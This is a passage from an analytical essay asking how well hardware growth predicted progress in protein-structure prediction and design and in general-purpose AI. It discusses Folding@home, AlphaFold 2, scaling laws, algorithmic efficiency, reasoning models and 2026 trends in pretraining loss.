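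Anton never appeared in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. It did most of its work in fixed-point arithmetic, which treats numbers as scaled integers, so few of its operations strictly counted as floating-point (FLOPs). A forecaster who followed the speed record would therefore have missed the largest jump in the field.

### Folding@home

Vijay Pande of Stanford University took advantage of capacity by starting Folding@home in 2000, in which volunteers lend their computers to run pieces of a simulation. Home computers on slow connections can't share the work of a single time step, so Pande's group gave each of them a separate short run and combined the results.

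They combined them with what mathematicians call a Markov state model. The researchers sort all the shapes in the runs into a few thousand states and count how often the protein moves from each state to each of the others in a fixed interval. The counts make a table T of probabilities. If p lists the chances that the protein is in each state now, then

p × T^n

gives the chances n intervals later. A process that takes a millisecond can therefore emerge from runs that each last a few microseconds. The method depends on the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one, which holds only if the researchers choose the states and the interval well.

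In 2010 Vincent Voelz and colleagues used Folding@home to simulate the folding of a 39-amino-acid part of the protein NTL9, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds. No run simulated more than about 40 microseconds, but the estimated folding rate agreed well with the measured one. They found various routes to the folded shape, whereas most of Anton's proteins had one main route. The two groups used different proteins and different rules for deciding when two routes count as the same, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

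Between 2000 and 2010, the length of time Folding@home could simulate grew about a millionfold, while the supercomputer speed record grew about 500-fold. Some of the difference came from new volunteers and graphics chips, but much of it came from the method.

Then the coronavirus pandemic brought in many volunteers. Williams reported in *Crowdsourced Protein Simulation Exceeds Supercomputers' Power* that Folding@home passed an exaflop in March 2020. No machine on the TOP500 did so until Frontier in 2022. The comparison favors Folding@home, because its total adds up the speeds of separate computers, mostly in 32-bit arithmetic, and such a network could never run LINPACK. The researchers simulated a total of a tenth of a second of movement in the virus's proteins. They found that the spike, which the virus uses to enter cells, opens much wider than earlier images had shown, and that the virus's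 proteins have more than 50 hidden pockets where a drug might attach. These findings are about how folded proteins move, which is mostly what the project was studying by 2020, despite its name.

### AlphaFold 2

Structure prediction has had its own contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), since 1994. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured but not yet published, and research groups submit predictions. The main score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, slightly less than the width of an atom.

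For the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from, the best group's typical score was roughly 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016. The supercomputer speed record rose more than 300-fold over that period. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score over all the proteins was 92.4, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Its typical error in the position of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group.

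AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind trained on known structures. It makes a prediction in four stages:

1. A program searches databases for related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a mutation at one often requires a matching change at the other.
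2. The network builds one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of amino acids. It passes information back and forth between them through 48 blocks of layers, which gradually make the distances consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
3. A final group of layers turns the second table into a position and orientation for each amino acid.
4. The network takes its own answer as a new starting point and repeats the process three times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

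No stage of AlphaFold 2 follows the chain through time or calculates the forces between its atoms. It learned the physics from examples of known structures, which laboratories had been depositing in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. The bank held about 170,000 structures by 2020. At a commonly quoted $100,000 per structure, repeating those measurements would cost around $17 billion. AlphaFold 2 also depended on cheap gene sequencing, which had filled databases with the sequences of related proteins. Its accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences.

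The computer, by contrast, was modest. DeepMind trained the network for about eleven days on 64 of Google's TPU v3 AI chips (128 cores), which had a combined theoretical speed of 7.9 petaflops at 16 bits. Fugaku, the top supercomputer of 2020, had a theoretical speed of about 2.15 exaflops at 16 bits, some 270 times as fast. In theory, it could have done the training run in about an hour. DeepMind did not need a record-breaking machine to train the design that worked, although it must have used far more computing than this on designs that it tried and abandoned.

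### Designing new proteins

Better prediction soon made design easier, and design was the part Drexler cared about. The most common task is to make a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen spot on another protein and so might block it, as many drugs do. Naughton explains in *How to Design Antibodies* that scientists used to screen billions of candidates in the laboratory to find a handful of good ones. BindCraft, a program from 2024, runs AlphaFold 2 backwards to find a chain that should fit the target, and for many targets a few dozen attempts are now enough.

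General-purpose AI models have begun to take over parts of this work. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude ran the specialised programs by itself, following one long set of written instructions. An outside company, Adaptyv, tested the designs. *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) stuck to their targets.

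In November 2026 OpenAI went further by having its models produce the protein shapes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the models used reasoning and ordinary code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, each with a marked site, and wrote programs that generated shapes for small proteins to fit those sites. A specialised model then proposed amino acid sequences for the shapes, and other models helped choose which proteins to make.

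Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the proteins, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. There were 18 hits for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, but only one for TrkA. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model from Baker's group, had higher rates in its original study, though such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and on what they count as binding. In other tests, GPT-6.2 also wrote the sequences. For three shapes that had never existed before, 14 of 107 proteins bound. When it redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182 redesigned versions still bound to their target.

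The models are weak at predicting whole structures from sequences, the task that AlphaFold 2 made famous. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* reports that OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on this task, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and anything below about 0.5 usually means the wrong overall fold. ESMFold2, a specialised model, averaged 0.93. The pattern fits Drexler's argument, since a designer can stay with shapes it handles well, while a predictor has to take whatever evolution produced. Some scientists suspect a less flattering explanation and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, question how far language models learn general rules of protein biology and how far they reproduce their training data. OpenAI responds that two of its successful sequences for one new shape differed at 44 positions.

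In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to a network that produces protein structures, so that a single system can answer in words or with a structure. The extra training lowered the model's score on a sample of general knowledge questions from 77.4% to 70.3%.

### What a hardware forecast would have given

Suppose a forecaster in 2001 had used IBM's estimate of 10^23 instructions to predict when the fastest computer could simulate a protein folding in a day of computing. That requires 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second. The fastest computer at the time ran at 7.2 teraflops, about 17.3 doublings short. Record speeds doubled every 1.05 years from 1993 to 2013, and that rate gives a forecast of 2019.

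AlphaFold 2 won its contest in 2020, so the 2019 forecast would have been close, but only by luck, because the date depends on choosing a protein that folds in 100 microseconds. A protein that takes a second to fold needs ten thousand times as many steps, and the same calculation gives 2033. Growth in supercomputer speed then slowed, and starting from LineShine's present speed, with a doubling every 2.2 years, moves the date to about 2053. The 2019 forecast was also for only one fast-folding protein a day on the world's fastest supercomputer. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which would have taken over 500,000 years at one a day.

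The forecaster would have been just as wrong about the method. The operation counts are very far apart:

| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Simulating 100 microseconds of folding (IBM's 2001 estimate) | 10^23 |
| Training AlphaFold 2 | At most 7.5 × 10^21 |
| Predicting one structure of 384 amino acids with AlphaFold 2 | Under 10^16 |

The last figure is about a minute of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip, excluding the database search. The operations differ in kind, but that hardly matters when the gap is a factor of ten million. A single training run of the network took less than a tenth of the computing that IBM had expected to use on one protein.

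Computer speed still affected when AlphaFold 2 arrived. The fastest supercomputer reached AlphaFold 2's training speed in 2011, when Japan's K Computer ran at 8.2 petaflops, but that machine cost more than $1 billion. By 2020 Google's list price for eight TPU v3 cores was $8 an hour, which puts the eleven-day training run at about $34,000. At that price a company can afford hundreds of failed attempts, and Moravec had argued in 1976 that fast computers lead to better ideas by allowing this kind of trial and error. Nobody could have trained the same network in 2011, though, because the Protein Data Bank then held less than half as many structures and the attention mechanism the network uses became popular only after 2017. A forecaster would therefore also have needed to know about the data and the network design, neither of which appears in the formula.

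### Folding itself

AlphaFold 2 did little to solve the other half of the problem, which is how a protein reaches its final shape. In a 2022 paper, *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane at Oxford compared the intermediate shapes that eight prediction programs, including AlphaFold 2, produce on the way to an answer with laboratory evidence about how real proteins fold. The programs did worse than a trivial rule based on features such as the length of the chain, and their intermediate shapes bore no relation to the measured ones.

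Newer networks are trained on data about how proteins move. In 2025 Sarah Lewis and colleagues at Microsoft published BioEmu, which they trained on known structures, laboratory measurements of stability and more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulations. It can generate thousands of the shapes that a protein adopts, in the right proportions, in about an hour on one graphics chip. The team compared some of its output with Anton's long runs. BioEmu can estimate how much time a protein spends folded, but it generates the shapes in no particular order, so it doesn't show how the protein gets from one to another or how long that takes.

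Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues found another source of data for *Learning millisecond protein dynamics from what is missing in NMR spectra* (*Nature*, October 2026). Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) gives a signal for each amino acid, but the signal can blur and vanish if that part of the protein moves over microseconds to milliseconds. The researchers trained a network to predict which signals were missing from thousands of old measurements, and it turned out to predict which parts of a protein move.

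Researchers still mostly rely on simulation to study the folding path itself, and IBM's kind of calculation remains useful there. The number of steps grows in proportion to the folding time, and the steps must be computed in order. A one-second fold at Anton's original rate would take about 160 years. Newer special-purpose machines are faster, and Markov models can spread the work over many computers, but a laboratory simulating an ordinary protein's folding from beginning to end gains very little from a new record on LINPACK.

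## How much of AI progress computing power explains

Training a large language model takes thousands of times as much computing as training AlphaFold 2 did, and AI companies spend billions of dollars on the chips. Hardware should therefore explain more of the progress in general-purpose AI than in protein prediction. How much more depends partly on which kind of computing a forecaster counts.

### From chips to operations

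Forecasters often use "computing power" to mean any of four quantities. Peak speed is a machine's theoretical maximum speed in FLOP/s. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it runs. Experiment compute is used for trial runs, in which developers test ideas and drop most of them.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, shows how peak speed turns into training compute. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The chips did useful work at about 40% of that speed, because they spent much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours, which is about 78 days on all the chips, or 6.8 million seconds:

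16,384 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 6.8 × 10^6 seconds = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

A second method gives nearly the same answer. The model has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The total is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta published. The chip-hours probably include some time lost to failures and restarts.

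Running the model takes only two operations per parameter for each token, or about 8 × 10^11 FLOP. At ten tokens a second, faster than most people read, it needs 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. But developers can use more computing at this stage. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. If it writes 50,000 tokens instead of 500, the answer takes a hundred times as much computing, with no change in the hardware or the training.

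Moravec and Bostrom compared a machine's speed with a brain's, which is closest to measuring the compute used for inference, or running a trained model. Cotra's biological anchors used training compute. Neither approach counts experiments separately, although Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its products.

### What more computing buys

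The best evidence that computing matters comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the resources used to build it. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its errors are measured by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and better predictions lower the loss.

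In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss falls smoothly as training compute C grows:

loss ∝ C^−0.05.

Training a model with ten times the computing power cuts its loss by about 11%. This pattern held over several powers of ten, so a company could use small models to predict the loss of a much larger one. Kaplan's team could therefore estimate how much more computing power would help, at least for this one measure, whereas Moravec had argued only that it would help.

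In 2020 Jared Kaplan's team advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, for about the same training compute, because it had learned from more than four times as much text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 2020 error partly to the small size of the models and to parameters that Kaplan's team had left out of the count. Hoffmann's team also included a minimum loss in their formula, since no model can predict text perfectly.

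Companies acted on these laws by increasing training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and other estimates go up to about 5-fold. At the 4.1-fold rate, training compute doubles every six months and rises about 22-fold in the 2.2 years that the TOP500 record now takes to double.

Better chips account for only part of this growth. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, more chips and faster chips each multiplied computing power by about 1.6 a year, or 2.6 together. The remaining factor of 1.6 has to come mainly from longer training runs and from giving each run a larger share of the machine. Runs can't keep getting longer at that rate. A run that takes three months now would take a year after three years of such growth, and its chips and methods would be out of date by the time it finished.

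### More from the same chips

Algorithmic efficiency has also risen quickly, so methods need less computation to reach a given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues review several attempts to measure this. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that matching AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill later argued that this estimate could be about ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to have larger budgets, making the two effects hard to separate.

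In the NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer contest, contestants use the same hardware to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain. Some of the gain comes from making better use of a particular chip, and a technique that works on a small model may not help a large one.

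| Measurement | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Language models (Whitfill's correction) | 2012–2023 | About 2,200 | 2.0 |
| Language models (2024 estimate) | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| Model comparison (Crox) | Up to 2025 | – | 3 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2024–2026 | 33 | About 5 |

These rates lead to very different forecasts. After five years, a task would need 1/32 as much computing if efficiency doubled every year, but less than 1/3,000 as much if it grew fivefold every year. The difference equals more than three years of growth in training compute.

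Part of the difficulty is that tests of ability go out of date as soon as models master them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into a single scale. They gave each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. They then found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models. The method makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, and it uses no information about dates or computing.

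On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. GPT-5 scored 2.65, higher than the 2.51 of xAI's Grok 4, although outside estimates put GPT-5's training compute at only about a fifth of Grok 4's.

Grok 4 may make progress in algorithms look faster than it is, because xAI seems to have relied more on scale than its competitors did. Matching an inefficient model takes a smaller improvement in algorithms than matching an efficient one. A single capability score also hides differences between companies' models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that used images. They estimate larger efficiency gains than earlier studies did, but consider the results broadly consistent.

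Anthropic gave a more direct indication in December 2026 of how far models can get without record training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some much less. These included models that advanced the state of the art. GPT-4, from early 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute had grown 4.1 times a year from there, the largest runs of mid-2026 would have used about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twenty times the threshold McCandlish gave.

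El Capitan, a machine on the TOP500, could have done such a run. It is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, and at 40% of its peak speed it would complete 10^26 operations in a little over two months. Its operators would still have needed Anthropic's methods and data.

McCandlish said "most" models, so a few could be much larger, possibly including the strongest. He also had a motive for making this claim, because he was arguing that regulators should not rely on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But the lower threshold he prefers, 10^25, would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so he was not obviously arguing in the company's interest.

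### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

If better algorithms and more computing contributed separately, a forecaster could multiply the two growth rates and work out each one's share. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measuring how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older design, whereas multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7. Even after including other improvements from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, far short of the estimated 22,000-fold gain.

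Until 2017 most language models were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced them, can relate every word directly to every earlier word. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimate that it would have needed 77 times as much as the Transformer at the amounts of computing used for training in 2017, and 352 times as much as an early type of Transformer at those used in 2023.

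The advantage could grow that much between 2017 and 2023 without any new invention because training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, or almost 5,000-fold over six years. The benefit of switching from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's also grows with compute, and it contributes another factor of 3.7 by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

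A new method has an efficiency gain of f(C) if it needs only C/f(C) operations to match what the old method achieves with C. Most earlier estimates assume that f rises over time but does not depend on C. If f rises with C instead, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Measured against an LSTM, algorithms seem to improve every year as budgets grow, but against a 2017 Transformer, the same years may show almost no improvement.

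The reconstruction extrapolates a long way, which is a large weakness. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a fourteen-thousandth of Llama 3.1 405B. Over so large a range, small errors in a measured exponent produce large errors in the result. The estimate for Hoffmann's recipe also assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they were.

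If the result holds, it changes the old argument between Moravec and McCarthy. McCarthy was right that AI needed new ideas, and the Transformer was one. But researchers need a fast machine to discover that a method of this kind is good. On the computers of the 1970s, the Transformer would have looked like a minor improvement, if anyone could have tested it at all.

Hardware also contributes to ideas through experiments. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the speedrun, who said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. That fits Moravec's point about trial and error. *My picture of the present in AI* accordingly counts experiment compute among the causes of better algorithms.

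Estimates of how much of AI progress comes from computing therefore depend on how credit is assigned. In the 2024 study, computing grew by seven powers of ten over about a decade and algorithms improved by a little over four, which attributes about 60% of the total to computing. Crox's later figures attribute slightly more than half to it. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%, leaving 20–40% for training compute and data together. The studies cover different periods, and algorithms may really have become more important. But all three estimates credit the Transformer's growing advantage to either computing or algorithms, although it depends on both.

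### Better models from the same base

Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. Scaling laws like those published in 2020 and 2022 describe only pretraining.

Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, has shown how much this leaves out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared pretraining loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on the Rosetta Stone method with a different numbering. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

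| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has better pretraining than either model but scores much lower than o3. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same text-prediction loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

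These gains changed the trend for the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rises by about 14 points a year with reasoning models and by 6 without them. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models.

The gains in o3 still depended on computing power, because reinforcement learning makes a model attempt enormous numbers of problems and the finished model then writes long answers. But o3 shows that a company can move its chips to a new use and get a large improvement that a forecaster would not have expected from the size of the pretraining run or the speed of the machine.

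### The fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss figures, meeting in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

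Steady growth in computing would not have produced such a bend. Under the 2020 law, if training compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by the same percentage every year, so the absolute drop gets slightly smaller. If growth of 4.1 times a year had produced the slow decline up to 2026, training compute would have had to grow by a factor of 4.1^7.1, or about 20,000, a year to make the loss fall 7.1 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024.

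But perhaps the slow years were the unusual ones. With computing power growing 4.1 times a year, the 2020 law implies that the loss falls by about 7% annually. Starting from GPT-3.5's 0.99 in 2022, that gives 0.75 after four years, very close to the 0.76 that OpenAI reports. Over the whole period, the loss fell about as much as the growth in computing power implied, though unevenly, with an early drop, a long pause and a rapid late decline. Some of the agreement must be luck. Kaplan's team measured the exponent on web text, not code. The calculation also leaves out better algorithms, which should have lowered the loss further, and the minimum loss, which would have kept it higher.

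In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw proposes a history that would fit this pattern. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. In early 2026 it solved the problem and used the saved-up ideas and hardware within a few months. OpenAI similarly credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to AI automating the work.

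The measurements might also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it could not have produced the fall in 2026. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and the two companies use different texts.

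The overall capability scores show no corresponding change in trend in early 2026. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggest models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that OpenAI's models got better at this while pretraining did not advance. This agrees with Kaplan's figures for o3, but METR presents it as a hypothesis.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out growth in computing as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. The public version of METR's report omits most of the evidence for the 80% figure.

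The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. This explains why the two speedups look alike, but it doesn't refute METR, which saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not. Under either explanation, a graph of Anthropic's hardware would not have shown when its speedup would come. Hardware still matters in METR's account, since AI systems that do research have to run on chips.

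### Hardware as a warning in 2026

Supercomputer rankings can stay the same while AI makes a major advance. The ten fastest machines on the TOP500 were the same in November 2026 as in June. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

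Five months is a short time, and a proof can depend on machines that a company bought years earlier. Longer hardware records make a fairer test:

| Series | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| TOP500 record | 1.38 | 2013–2026 |
| Leading AI machines | 2.5 | 2019–2025 |
| AI chips sold each quarter | About 2.5 | Since 2024 |
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1 | Up to 2024 |
| Computing available to OpenAI | About 4 | 2023–2025 |

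The TOP500 record was a misleading indicator because its growth slowed while AI progress sped up. The speed of the leading AI machines and the sales of AI chips would have led a forecaster to expect, correctly, that rapid progress would continue. Neither sped up before 2026, except that chip sales surged in 2023 and then grew more slowly. That surge was at best a warning three years early, and it gave no indication of what was coming.

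Training compute was once the best single indicator of AI progress, because scaling laws relate it to measured model performance. It has become less useful now that companies keep the figures secret, put more of their computing into reinforcement learning and generating long answers, and can advance the state of the art with less than 10^26 FLOP.

The total computing available to each leading company is probably the best of the five indicators. It limits training, inference and experiments together, so it accounts for shifts from one to another. OpenAI's total rose 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, while the loss of its base models hardly changed. If gw is right, that combination was the warning, because it meant OpenAI had a great deal of hardware it had not yet used to improve pretraining. Outsiders could estimate the hardware, but they could not see the loss until November 2026, when the rush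 was well under way.

Even with both series, a forecaster would not have known which abilities to expect. OpenAI writes that it was not clear beforehand what models would be able to do at each level of loss. It now expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. At the 2026 pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. Under the 2020 law, with computing power growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, it would take 14 to 19 months.
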